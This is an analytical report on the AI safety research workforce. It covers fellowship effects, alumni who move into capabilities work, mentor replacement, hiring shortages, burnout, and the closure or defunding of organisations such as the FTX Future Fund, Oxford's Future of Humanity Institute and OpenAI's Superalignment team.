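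MATS could run such a study on its summer 2026 round by comparing the 63 people on its waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers. Because selection is noisy, the two groups should be fairly similar. If 80% of the fellows and 65% of the waiting list were in the field two years later, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so one cohort would barely be enough to tell the effect from chance. Combining three similar cohorts would cut the margin to about 9 points.

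This would measure the effect of MATS, not of fellowships in general. Many people on the waiting list would join another programme, and a few would get into MATS when others declined. Funders would need to know both effects, since a fellowship might be excellent for its participants but add little to the field if they would otherwise have joined an equally good one.

### Alumni who work on capabilities

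Some fellows go on to make AI systems more capable instead of safer. In the 2024 MATS survey, one person out of 72 (1.4%) put themselves in this category. MATS later explained that two more alumni from the period had also chosen it but replied too late to be counted. Including them would raise the share to about 4%. One of the three was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The other two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, though one of them also worked on alignment.

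Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni from his nine fellowships, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may do security or policy work, so the share in capabilities research could be smaller. But his figure leaves out people at other AI companies, and it can't show whether someone on a safety team spends part of the week improving products.

The two kinds of work overlap. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview, Kidd said that most of the field's money and people now seem to support a plan to build AI systems that can speed up alignment research. A researcher who makes a model better at running experiments helps with that plan and probably also with building the next, more capable model. Kidd compared MATS to an index fund because it backs many approaches rather than one. This protects MATS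 if its favourite idea turns out to be wrong, but it also means supporting work that some of its mentors may consider useless or harmful.

Some critics blame incentives more than individual choices. Frontier labs have the most money and the most prestigious jobs, so a programme that becomes good at finding machine-learning talent will tend to supply those labs. One critic complained that many recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputes this and says its standards have risen. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts MATS compared, which doesn't support a fall in quality or a large rise. But mentors were rating fellows' project work, so a fellow with no interest in safety could get a high score.

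People may also leave safety work long after a survey has counted them as retained. A critic replying to *AI safety undervalues founders* cited Mechanize as a company whose founders came from the safety world. Its founders had worked at Epoch AI, and the company builds training environments for AI agents, with the long-term aim of automating all work.

Whether a programme is worthwhile when some of its alumni move to capabilities work depends partly on how harmful that work is. If 80 of every 100 alumni work on safety and 4.5 work on capabilities, the average person in capabilities would have to do about 18 times as much harm as the average person in safety does good for the harm to cancel out the good. Few people would put the ratio that high. But this calculation gives the programme credit and blame for everything its alumni do, including what they would have done without it.

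Suppose that without the programme, 70 of the 100 would have worked on safety and two on capabilities. The programme then adds ten people to safety and 2.5 to capabilities, so its benefit is cancelled out if each person working on capabilities does only four times as much harm as each person working on safety does good. If ten of the 100 would otherwise have worked on capabilities, the programme has reduced that number by more than half. This is plausible for a programme that recruits experienced machine-learning engineers, who could often have joined a lab without its help. A student who had never considered an AI career is a more worrying case.

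People also disagree about whether the safety teams at frontier labs do good, and those who think the teams mainly help labs sell more powerful models would count their members as a harm. MATS has said that more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, but it didn't give a number for each. A breakdown by employer and team would let people with different views do their own calculation. On the present evidence, training seems worth continuing if safety work at labs is useful, because the known losses to capabilities work are small. Better retention figures would make little difference to someone who thinks safety work at labs isn't useful.

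### Do mentors replace themselves?

MATS's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of retained fellows who must become mentors for mentors to replace themselves, which means a reproduction number, R, of at least 1. The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If each mentor takes part in one cohort a year for five years and 80% of fellows stay in the field, one mentor produces 1.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 4.8 people who stay. About 21% of them must become mentors for R to reach 1. If retention is only 36%, the lowest figure consistent with the 2024 survey, 46% of those who stay must become mentors.

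The number of fellows per mentor matters just as much. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or 3.15 fellows per mentor. MATS runs multiple cohorts a year, so some mentors may take on fellows more than once a year. The table shows the share of stayers who would have to become mentors in each case, still assuming five years of mentoring.

| Fellows per mentor per year | 36% retention | 80% retention | 90% retention |
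|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (summer 2026 ratio, one cohort a year) | 46% | 21% | 19% |
| 2.4 (summer 2026 ratio, two cohorts a year) | 23% | 10% | 9% |
| 3.15 (winter 2023–24 ratio, one cohort a year) | 18% | 8% | 7% |

Having fewer fellows per mentor doesn't necessarily lower R. Alumni told MATS in 2024 that mentors with little time had been less useful, so closer supervision might raise both retention and the share of fellows who become mentors. But if it takes two mentors to train one good researcher, the field needs more mentors to train the same number of people.

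The 80% figure is probably too high for this purpose. A fellow may need five years or more to become a mentor, and most of the alumni it covers had finished their programme less than five years earlier. If 80% stay for two years and people continue to leave at the same rate, 57% will remain after five. With 1.2 fellows per mentor, the share of stayers who must become mentors then rises from 21% to 29%.

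The estimate also leaves out much of the mentoring in the field. A mentor who takes one MATS fellow each summer may supervise three junior colleagues for the rest of the year, and those colleagues may later become mentors too. Counting only MATS fellows would then understate R. Repeated fellowships can overstate it, because a future mentor who did both ERA and MATS could count as a success for both programmes.

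No published source measures the share of alumni who become mentors, but the number of founders allows a rough estimate. If 10% of MATS's alumni have co-founded organisations and all of these founders supervise newcomers, then at 1.2 fellows per mentor and five years of mentoring, they alone would bring R to 0.6. Their actual contribution is probably smaller, because some run product companies or have no junior staff. Alumni who have become mentors without founding anything would add to R, and there may be many of them. MATS, at least, doesn't seem to lack volunteers, since it accepted only 27% of those who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, but this doesn't show how many good supervisors the field has.

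Much of the missing information is already public. The MATS website lists alumni and past mentors, and matching the names would show how many people have been both. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, another research mentoring programme, to study which research topics the programmes favour. Someone could check the same lists for former fellows. Neither source would include people who supervise staff at a lab or students at a university, so a proper count would also need a short survey.

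The alumni of MATS's first four programmes would be a good group to start with, because they finished about three to five years ago. A researcher wouldn't need to know how many had stayed, because the share who stay multiplied by the share of stayers who become mentors is the share of all alumni who become mentors. With 1.2 fellows per mentor and five years of mentoring, that share has to be one in six, or about 26 of the 157, for R to reach 1. The researcher would have to ask each person how many newcomers they had supervised, for how long, and whether anyone else had shared the work. A count made now would miss those who become mentors later, but if it had already passed 26, mentors trained at MATS would be on course to replace themselves.

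## Hiring, supervision and burnout in surveys and interviews

MATS turned down nearly three-quarters of the people who applied to mentor its winter 2026 fellows, yet employers in AI safety say they can't find enough senior people to supervise junior staff. Both could be true, because mentoring one fellow for twelve weeks is a much smaller job than managing an employee for years, and some of the people MATS turned down may not have been good supervisors.

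### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at frontier labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and grantmakers. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and only a minority of the interviews dealt with policy and governance. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which gives his overall impressions and mostly omits how many people held each view.

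The interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. An organisation may therefore have the money to hire ten more juniors but nobody to supervise them, so it looks instead for people who can choose their own research questions and work almost alone. Most of those people are already senior.

Employers also become very cautious about hiring, because a weak hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. They learn more from a trusted researcher who has worked with the candidate than from a CV, an interview or even a publication. Ordinary academic references don't help much because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

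Fellowships serve partly as long job trials. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them test four or five times as many people.

A lack of supervisors isn't the only limit on hiring. Some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't get permission to hire them. Many safety jobs at frontier labs involve building new methods into the labs' products. In this work, a change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text mustn't make it worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this, and labs mostly give the jobs to engineers they already employ. A lab could therefore renew this part of its safety staff without hiring any former fellows.

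MATS has a stake in these findings. It trains junior researchers, depends on donors, and asked for donations at the end of the report, so it benefits from the claim that employers rely on fellowships to find good people. But MATS also reported that employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work, which a training programme has little reason to invent. A bigger weakness is that MATS interviewed only employers and funders. Job applicants might have blamed the same shortage on unreasonable hiring standards.

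### Why the shortage could persist

Suppose an organisation has ten senior researchers who each supervise two juniors at a time. Juniors take four years to become senior, and half of them stay in the field. The organisation then produces 2.5 new seniors a year. If one of its ten seniors leaves the field each year, the field gains a net 1.5 seniors a year.

If the organisation hires only people who need no supervision, it can still grow by recruiting from other organisations in the field, but it no longer adds senior people to the field. If every organisation did the same, the field would lose a tenth of its senior people each year and could replace them only from outside.

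Each employer may still be making a sensible choice. Training a junior takes time away from current projects, and the junior may later leave for another organisation. Labour economists have long recognised this problem with training people in skills that other employers also want. A donor who cares about the whole field could pay for supervision directly, for example by funding two days a week of a senior researcher's time on the condition that the researcher spends it with trainees.

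None of MATS Research's six recommendations does this. Three would help employers choose between candidates, through longer assessments, short trials and standard evaluations from mentors, but better selection alone mostly changes which juniors get the few available places. The other three would give trainees experience of large codebases, placements in policy work and a broader view of the field. These could still help, because better-prepared juniors would need less supervision.

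If 80% of the estimated 1,750 to 2,190 first-time fellows in 2026 stayed in the field, and a quarter of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count could supervise, each supervisor would have to take on five or six new juniors that year. This overstates the load on supervisors, because many of the programmes are part-time, some fellows return to university, and McAleese probably undercounted academics. But the field would still struggle to supervise this many people properly.

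Research managers could take over some of the supervision. They help researchers plan projects, meet deadlines and deal with problems, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers. A junior researcher would still need an expert to judge their ideas, but perhaps for one hour a week instead of three.

### Generalists, managers and founders

Organisations also say they can't find enough generalists, who run projects, programmes and offices instead of doing research. The MATS interviewees saw growing demand for people to manage work across organisations and turn technical findings into policy. They said many technically strong candidates in governance don't know which agencies exist or how a government makes decisions. People learn much of this by working in government, so another research fellowship wouldn't teach it.

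Some field-builders say that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer are qualified. They base this on their own experience and what they have heard from other organisations. Some of them run training for generalists, which gives them a stake like MATS's. For example, Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, in 2026.

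One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Employers that still can't fill a post with so many applicants must be asking for an unusual combination of qualities, or choosing badly. They often want both management experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, but many candidates have only one, such as committed juniors who have never run anything or experienced managers who are new to the subject.

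People disagree about how much a manager needs to know about AI safety. In a small organisation, a programme manager may make important strategic decisions every week, and some employers say newcomers need months to learn enough to make them well. One experienced manager replied that a good programme manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that management is much harder to teach. If that is right, employers could remove part of the shortage by changing their requirements. Nobody seems to have compared how managers hired for their knowledge of AI safety and those hired for their management skill perform after a year.

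These accounts are unsystematic. Measuring the shortage would require tracking many vacancies and recording how long each stayed open and how many applicants met requirements set in advance, but no such figures are public for AI safety. In a survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for. But the survey collected opinions and covered the whole movement, not just AI safety.

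Vacancy figures could also miss a shortage of leaders. If a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty. The organisation then has no vacancy, but it has one fewer researcher and its new director may manage poorly.

The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker still. Nobody has published solid evidence of one, and no incubator seems to have publicly reported lacking promising founders. A shortage would not be surprising if Kidd is right that founders get too little status. Coefficient Giving's call for founders suggests that it wants more than it has, but its budget is growing so fast that it might want more even if there had been enough a year earlier.

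### How experienced researchers are, and how alike

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through one international conference. They had 4.4 years of experience on average. A third had one or two years, and six had ten or more. They may have had less experience in safety and ethics specifically, because the question asked about research on "AI or AI-related topics".

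The sample is young but may have enough potential supervisors. Forty-three people had at least five years of experience and 50 had less, so if five years were enough to supervise, there would be almost one supervisor for each junior person. Employers in the MATS interviews probably had a higher standard in mind.

The two groups also worked in different places. In the survey, 71% of respondents worked or studied at universities, where supervising students is part of a professor's job. Another 19% were at nonprofits and 7.5% were in industry. Nonprofits and frontier labs could therefore be short of supervisors even if universities have enough. If so, a nonprofit that can't supervise juniors might do better to fund PhD places than to create more short fellowships.

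A student's supervisor may be unable to teach what the student wants to learn. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, and some of those who wanted to study how AI affects people described supervisors or institutions that discouraged it. One planned to include such work in a PhD that would look like ordinary AI research. The people who agreed to interviews probably cared more than most about this kind of work, so these conflicts may be less common among researchers in general.

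A field can become more uniform if supervisors teach only their own methods and employers hire mostly through people they know. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a related criticism, describing a close community with roots in effective altruism whose forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce a shared set of beliefs. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work when they warn of ideological homogeneity. In their own survey, technical researchers collaborated less with other disciplines than governance or social researchers did.

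Ahmed and colleagues explain how a community could come to think alike, but they don't measure how much its members agree or compare them with people in other young fields. Close networks are useful to employers with little time, who can get an honest opinion of a candidate in one phone call. But hiring this way mainly hurts people from outside, who may have fifteen years of experience but nobody in the field to vouch for them. It may also reduce the field's response diversity, because people who learned from the same few mentors are likely to miss the same problems.

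### Who is thinking of leaving

When a supervisor leaves, the field also loses the people that supervisor would have trained. The best-known recent figures on strain come from an anonymous survey about psychological challenges by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning and wellbeing. The survey was open to anyone who worked, or had worked, on high-impact problems, including AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health.

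The organisation's founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The number of people who answered each question varied from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway through. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Of those who answered, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% reported imposter syndrome, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 56% reported guilt. The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

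The sample doesn't represent AI safety, because it covers many causes and Greenberg gave no separate figures for people working on AI. An invitation to discuss psychological challenges will appeal most to people who have had them. On the other hand, people who burned out and left may no longer read the forum where Clearer Thinking posted the invitation. With so few answers, the 45% could also be off by about 9 to 13 percentage points in either direction by chance.

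The 45% also doesn't show how many people will leave. It counts someone who thought about leaving during one bad month the same as someone who is writing a resignation letter, and it includes people who only considered working less. Suppose that 45% of a field's workers are considering leaving at any given time and nobody else leaves. If one in ten of them leaves each year, 79% of the original group will remain after five years. If one in three leaves, only 44% will. The survey can't distinguish between these cases, but a follow-up of the same people a year or two later could.

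Burnout can also reduce renewal without anyone leaving. A tired researcher may give up mentoring first, because research has deadlines. If a mentor stops after three years instead of five and everything else stays the same, the reproduction number R falls by 40%. A retention survey would still count that person as working in the field.

### Moral weight or insecure work

One explanation for the strain is that people who think their work might help prevent human extinction find it hard to justify an evening off. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for the podcast, had spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described patients in a "low-grade emergency state" who checked the news compulsively and felt they couldn't slow down.

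The high figure for guilt supports this explanation. But only 22% of respondents reported a fear of death, far fewer than reported imposter syndrome or difficulty switching off. Greenberg also suggested a more ordinary cause, that people may compete for admiration by working the longest hours. This happens in law firms and banks too.

The other explanation is that many people in AI safety, like postdoctoral researchers, have insecure jobs in a competitive field. The table compares the Clearer Thinking survey with studies of early-career academics, including two large surveys by the journal Nature.

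| Problem | Clearer Thinking survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work taking over the rest of life | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns (Nature, 2019) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving science over work-related mental health (Nature, 2020) |

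The questions differ, so a gap of about ten points means little. Choosing a problem from a list is also easier than ranking it among your top five concerns. The comparison gives no clear evidence that people working on high-impact problems are under more strain than young academics.

Supporters of the first explanation reply that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and few permanent jobs. They argue that AI safety has more money, so similar levels of strain must have an additional cause. This is a reasonable point about someone with a permanent job at a frontier lab. It is less convincing for someone who goes from a twelve-week fellowship to a six-month extension and then to a short grant, applying again each time. Postdocs, by comparison, often have contracts of a year or more. Half of the 18 people MATS reached after one of its extensions were working independently or had no job.

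There is no public count of how many people in AI safety have permanent jobs, so which of these situations is typical is hard to say. A better survey would ask about contracts as well as mental health. If the moral weight of the work were the main cause of strain, permanent staff at safety organisations would report about as much strain as people on short grants, and more than permanent staff doing similar work elsewhere in AI. If job insecurity were the main cause, strain would depend mostly on the type of contract. A difference between fields wouldn't prove that the work itself causes strain, however, because people prone to worry might be more likely to choose a career in preventing disasters.

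Both explanations are probably true for some people, and the remedies differ. A therapist who understands the subject may help someone who can't stop thinking about extinction, but can't do much about short grants. Longer grants would help with insecurity and give trainees more time to learn. They seem worth trying before anyone settles the question, though the same budget would then support fewer people.

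### Learning judgement when AI does the junior work

Employers in the MATS Research interviews expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior people who mainly carry out technical work. Some teams at frontier labs said that in three years AI had "completely changed" how they worked. Senior engineers got more out of the tools because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and told the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

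Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would place more value on people who can create entirely new research directions. It is hard to know how much to trust these forecasts, because MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs held up. The interviews took place in late 2025, and AI tools have improved a good deal since. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI systems had done alignment work themselves.

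The skill employers most want and find hardest to teach is research taste, their term for knowing which questions are promising and when to give up on an idea. Researchers have usually developed it by running experiments for someone else, getting many wrong and finding out why. If AI systems run those experiments, junior researchers may lose this way of learning it.

The cost of training juniors also goes up. Suppose a junior costs an organisation $150,000 a year, including the supervisor's time, and does work worth $130,000. The organisation is in effect paying $20,000 a year for the chance of having a senior researcher later. If AI agents can do the same work for $30,000, the junior's work is worth only $30,000 to the organisation, and that chance now costs $120,000 a year. Many employers would stop paying for it, even if they all expected to need senior researchers in 2031.

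Outside money could cover the difference. Medicare pays part of the cost of training doctors in American hospitals, and philanthropists already fund AI safety fellowships in a similar way. But three months in a fellowship is little time to develop judgement, so funders might have to pay for two or three years of training. That would probably come too late to be worthwhile for a donor who expects transformative AI by 2028.

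Automation could also help juniors learn faster. A student who once spent four months on one experiment might use AI agents to run ten and see which ideas worked. Choosing the ten would be good practice for choosing research directions. This seems most likely to work when an experiment gives a clear answer. In areas where a result can look convincing and still be wrong, a beginner could learn the wrong lesson from all ten.

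Juniors could also learn by checking other people's work, and AI safety seems to need more such checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. This was a small pilot with one person coding all the papers, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be well above zero. A fellowship could ask each trainee to reproduce a recent result, in some cases one produced by an AI system, and explain any difference. Trainees would learn how research goes wrong, and the field would find out which of its results hold up. Trainees would still need someone experienced to point out the errors they had missed.

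## Closures and lost funding in AI safety since 2022

When an organisation closes or loses its funding, junior researchers can lose their salary and their supervisor at the same time. Four cases since 2022 are publicly documented well enough to trace. The FTX Future Fund collapsed, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, and the founder of an alignment group at New York University (NYU) left for Anthropic.

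The four cases involve some of the same people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, was an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped run the Future Fund, and then worked on Superalignment until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, to work on AI safety, biosecurity and other long-term risks. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's whole team resigned.

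It is unclear how much of the $160 million was paid out. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the grants at around $100 million, but that figure may be rough or exclude unpaid promises. AI safety's share is also uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, a machine-written page, attributes about $32 million of the first $132 million to AI safety. If that share stayed the same, AI safety was due about $39 million of the $160 million.

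The field also lost the growth it had expected, but some of the money for that growth was never really available. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking FTX customers' money, so if the Future Fund had given $1 billion a year, some of it might have belonged to those customers.

Some grantees never got their money. A PhD candidate at Cambridge told Reuters he had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Those who had been paid risked having to return the money, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company try to recover some recent payments, especially those from its last 90 days. Suppose a small group received $400,000 in September 2022 and had spent half by the time FTX failed. It couldn't safely spend the other half, and it might have to repay $200,000 it no longer had.

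FTX's lawyers later investigated $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety. Most grantees faced possible claims for two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, except against people who had agreed to extend it.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap. It gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change their career plans. That sum is about 2% of what AI safety was due, but it excludes Open Philanthropy's separately listed grants to affected organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered fast grants.

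The effect on organisations is harder to see. McAleese's list shows five fewer technical organisations opening in 2023 than in either 2022 or 2024, which fits a funding shock but could easily be chance. He recorded no closures in 2022 or 2023. But Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that everyone was getting projects funded in the summer of 2022 and that MATS, which never took FTX money, was one of the few to survive. Both accounts could be right, because many of those projects did field-building, and a list of research organisations compiled in 2025 would miss most of them.

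Kidd also recalled that many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that summer and very few found jobs. Some who left the field in 2023 might therefore have left even if FTX had stayed solvent.

In total, later grants more than replaced the estimated $39 million lost. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 alone were over four times that amount. But the field had lost a large funder that made its own decisions. The Future Fund had a core team of five and also let outsiders, called regrantors, choose some of its grants. Manifund has since run a smaller regranting scheme.

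### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. It began to focus on AI around 2011, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute wide attention. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

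The institute had plenty of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Much of this remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then, in 2020, stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. Sandberg recalls that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

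Senior and junior researchers left over the next few years. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. McAleese's technical list gives it 10 FTEs. Most of the losses came before the closure, so measuring from that date would make the damage look small. A fair comparison would start in 2020.

Some of the shrinkage at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also renewed the field by producing new organisations. Allan Dafoe joined the institute in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which grew into its largest team. In 2021 the team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Much earlier, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the institute, had become the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for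 the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute claims to have inspired a "vibrant ecosystem of organizations". Inspiration is hard to measure, but GovAI is good evidence because it took an existing team and research programme from the institute. These organisations grew out of the institute while it was still open, so if the faculty had closed it in 2012, there might have been no team to become GovAI.

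Former staff went to industry, government and nonprofits. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked with him on governance, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Evans runs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Robert Long, who had led work on whether AI systems could be sentient, co-founded the nonprofit Eleos AI. Toby Ord stayed in Oxford, and Bostrom left and set up his own small research organisation.

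It is less clear that anything has replaced the institute's training of young researchers. Its Research Scholars Programme gave them two years to learn and to choose their own questions, and its doctoral scholarships went to students in subjects from law to zoology. Most of today's fellowships last a few months and expect fellows to work on a mentor's topic.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the institute's side. Sandberg worked there for most of its history and warns that his account is incomplete and biased. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty, but Oxford has said very little about its reasons. The institute may also have contributed to the dispute. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the final report says that building a stable relationship with the faculty might have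 required more effort on university politics.

A second donor would not have saved the institute, because a university group needs its host's permission to hire people and spend money. A funder comparing the risks of different groups should therefore consider each group's host as well as its budget.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over those four years.

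Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power the team received. Its promise to provide it set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first ten months without formally breaking the promise.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead* reported that his new team would study how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, how a weak model can train a stronger one, and how to automate alignment research. These were also Superalignment's main topics, so the research continued at another company almost without a break. Some researchers already at Anthropic would report to Leike, and he was looking for more.

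Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which publishes almost nothing about its research, and Aschenbrenner started an investment firm. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over much of its alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. There is no complete public list of the original team, so the share who stayed in safety work is unknown.

OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit everyone. A month later it closed its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, left and later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI. In early 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the newer team as well and moved its seven members to other teams. The team's leader,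 Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

OpenAI still has teams for alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight, and plans one for misalignment research, according to Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. But the review found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda.

Breaking up a team may do little damage if its members continue the same research elsewhere in the company. But their new managers may have other priorities, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the research has continued. OpenAI published a goal, a deadline and a budget for its Superalignment team, which outsiders could check against what the company did. It has made no comparable public commitment for its later teams.

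### Are safety researchers gathering in fewer companies?

Leike and Schulman were among several senior people who joined Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had built OpenAI's model policy research team, went there to work under Leike, according to *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, a repost of a news story. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. In *Career Update*, he said that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become so difficult that he could no longer do the work he thought most important.

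Moves like these could make the field more fragile. If five companies have 20 safety researchers each, and one company hires five from each of the others, it will employ 40 of the 100. A crisis at that company would then affect twice as many people as before, even though the field is the same size.

Some researchers also left AI companies for government or nonprofits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left and founded a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute and then started the nonprofit Resolution. Such departures get less attention when the researcher is unknown than when a famous researcher joins a famous company. McAleese's 2025 staff figures for the labs can't show a trend without comparable figures for earlier years. Well-known researchers are probably becoming more concentrated in the labs, but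 this hasn't been shown for the field as a whole.

Whether concentrating safety researchers at one company would be harmful depends partly on how well other companies can use their research. If Anthropic publishes a better way of supervising models, OpenAI can use it. But only someone at OpenAI can adapt the method to its own models, or argue for delaying a release if the results are bad. On the other hand, Carlini thought he couldn't do his most important work at DeepMind, so his staying there might have kept researchers more evenly spread without making anyone safer.

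### The NYU Alignment Research Group

Sam Bowman, a professor of linguistics and data science, started the NYU Alignment Research Group in 2022 with about a dozen researchers and some funding from Open Philanthropy. In his founding post for NYU, he called university labs "mostly just labels for clusters of people". He was already on sabbatical at Anthropic. According to an older NYU profile, he was on extended leave, still advising research at the university but taking no new students. His website now describes him as having led the group "during 2022-24".

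The group seems to have stayed open after losing its founder, although McAleese's list has it closing in 2024 with five full-time-equivalent staff. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a network of outside researchers who help Microsoft test AI systems, and had received an unrestricted gift of $25,000. The announcement names Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. Bowman's name may be out of date, but the other two are professors at NYU, and He He's website also lists the group.

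This lowers the 2024 closure rate on McAleese's list from 6% to 4%, or to 2% if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also counted as open. It also leaves no closures among the groups on his list that opened from 2021 to 2023, which makes it even more likely that the list omits small groups that closed unnoticed.

The people around the group went to companies and universities. Michael, a research scientist at NYU, went on to lead a safety laboratory at the data company Scale AI and then joined Meta. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He supervised together, became an assistant professor at George Washington University and can now train his own students.

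He's former students and postdocs show a similar split. All three who finished PhDs in 2024 went to companies, while all three postdocs who left in 2023 and 2024 became assistant professors. Six people are too few to establish a general rule, and not all of them worked on safety, but half now have jobs that include supervising newcomers.

NYU's main loss was the students Bowman would have taken on. When he started the group, he expected to hire a couple more PhD students in the next round of applications. He leads a research group at Anthropic, so he may be training more people there than he could have at NYU. But a company can end their projects or decide not to publish them. Gofman and Jin's study of AI professors who left for industry raises another concern, because the students left behind founded fewer companies.

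### The people nobody followed

Bowman, Leike and Bostrom are easy to trace because they have personal websites and journalists report where they go. The Cambridge student who lost his grant appears in a news story, but there is no later report of what he did. Case histories like these will therefore make recovery look easier than it was for most people.

Researchers who left Oxford, OpenAI or NYU in 2024 also benefited from looking for work while AI companies and safety funders were expanding. Fewer of them would have stayed in the field if they had lost their jobs during a slump.

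The Future Fund's published list of grants and regrants could be used to study less famous people. A researcher could find out what everyone on the list who received money for AI safety was doing in November 2024, and compare them with people who got similar grants from Open Philanthropy in the same months. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be a natural experiment, much like the studies of scientists who died suddenly, because FTX failed for reasons unrelated to its grantees' research.

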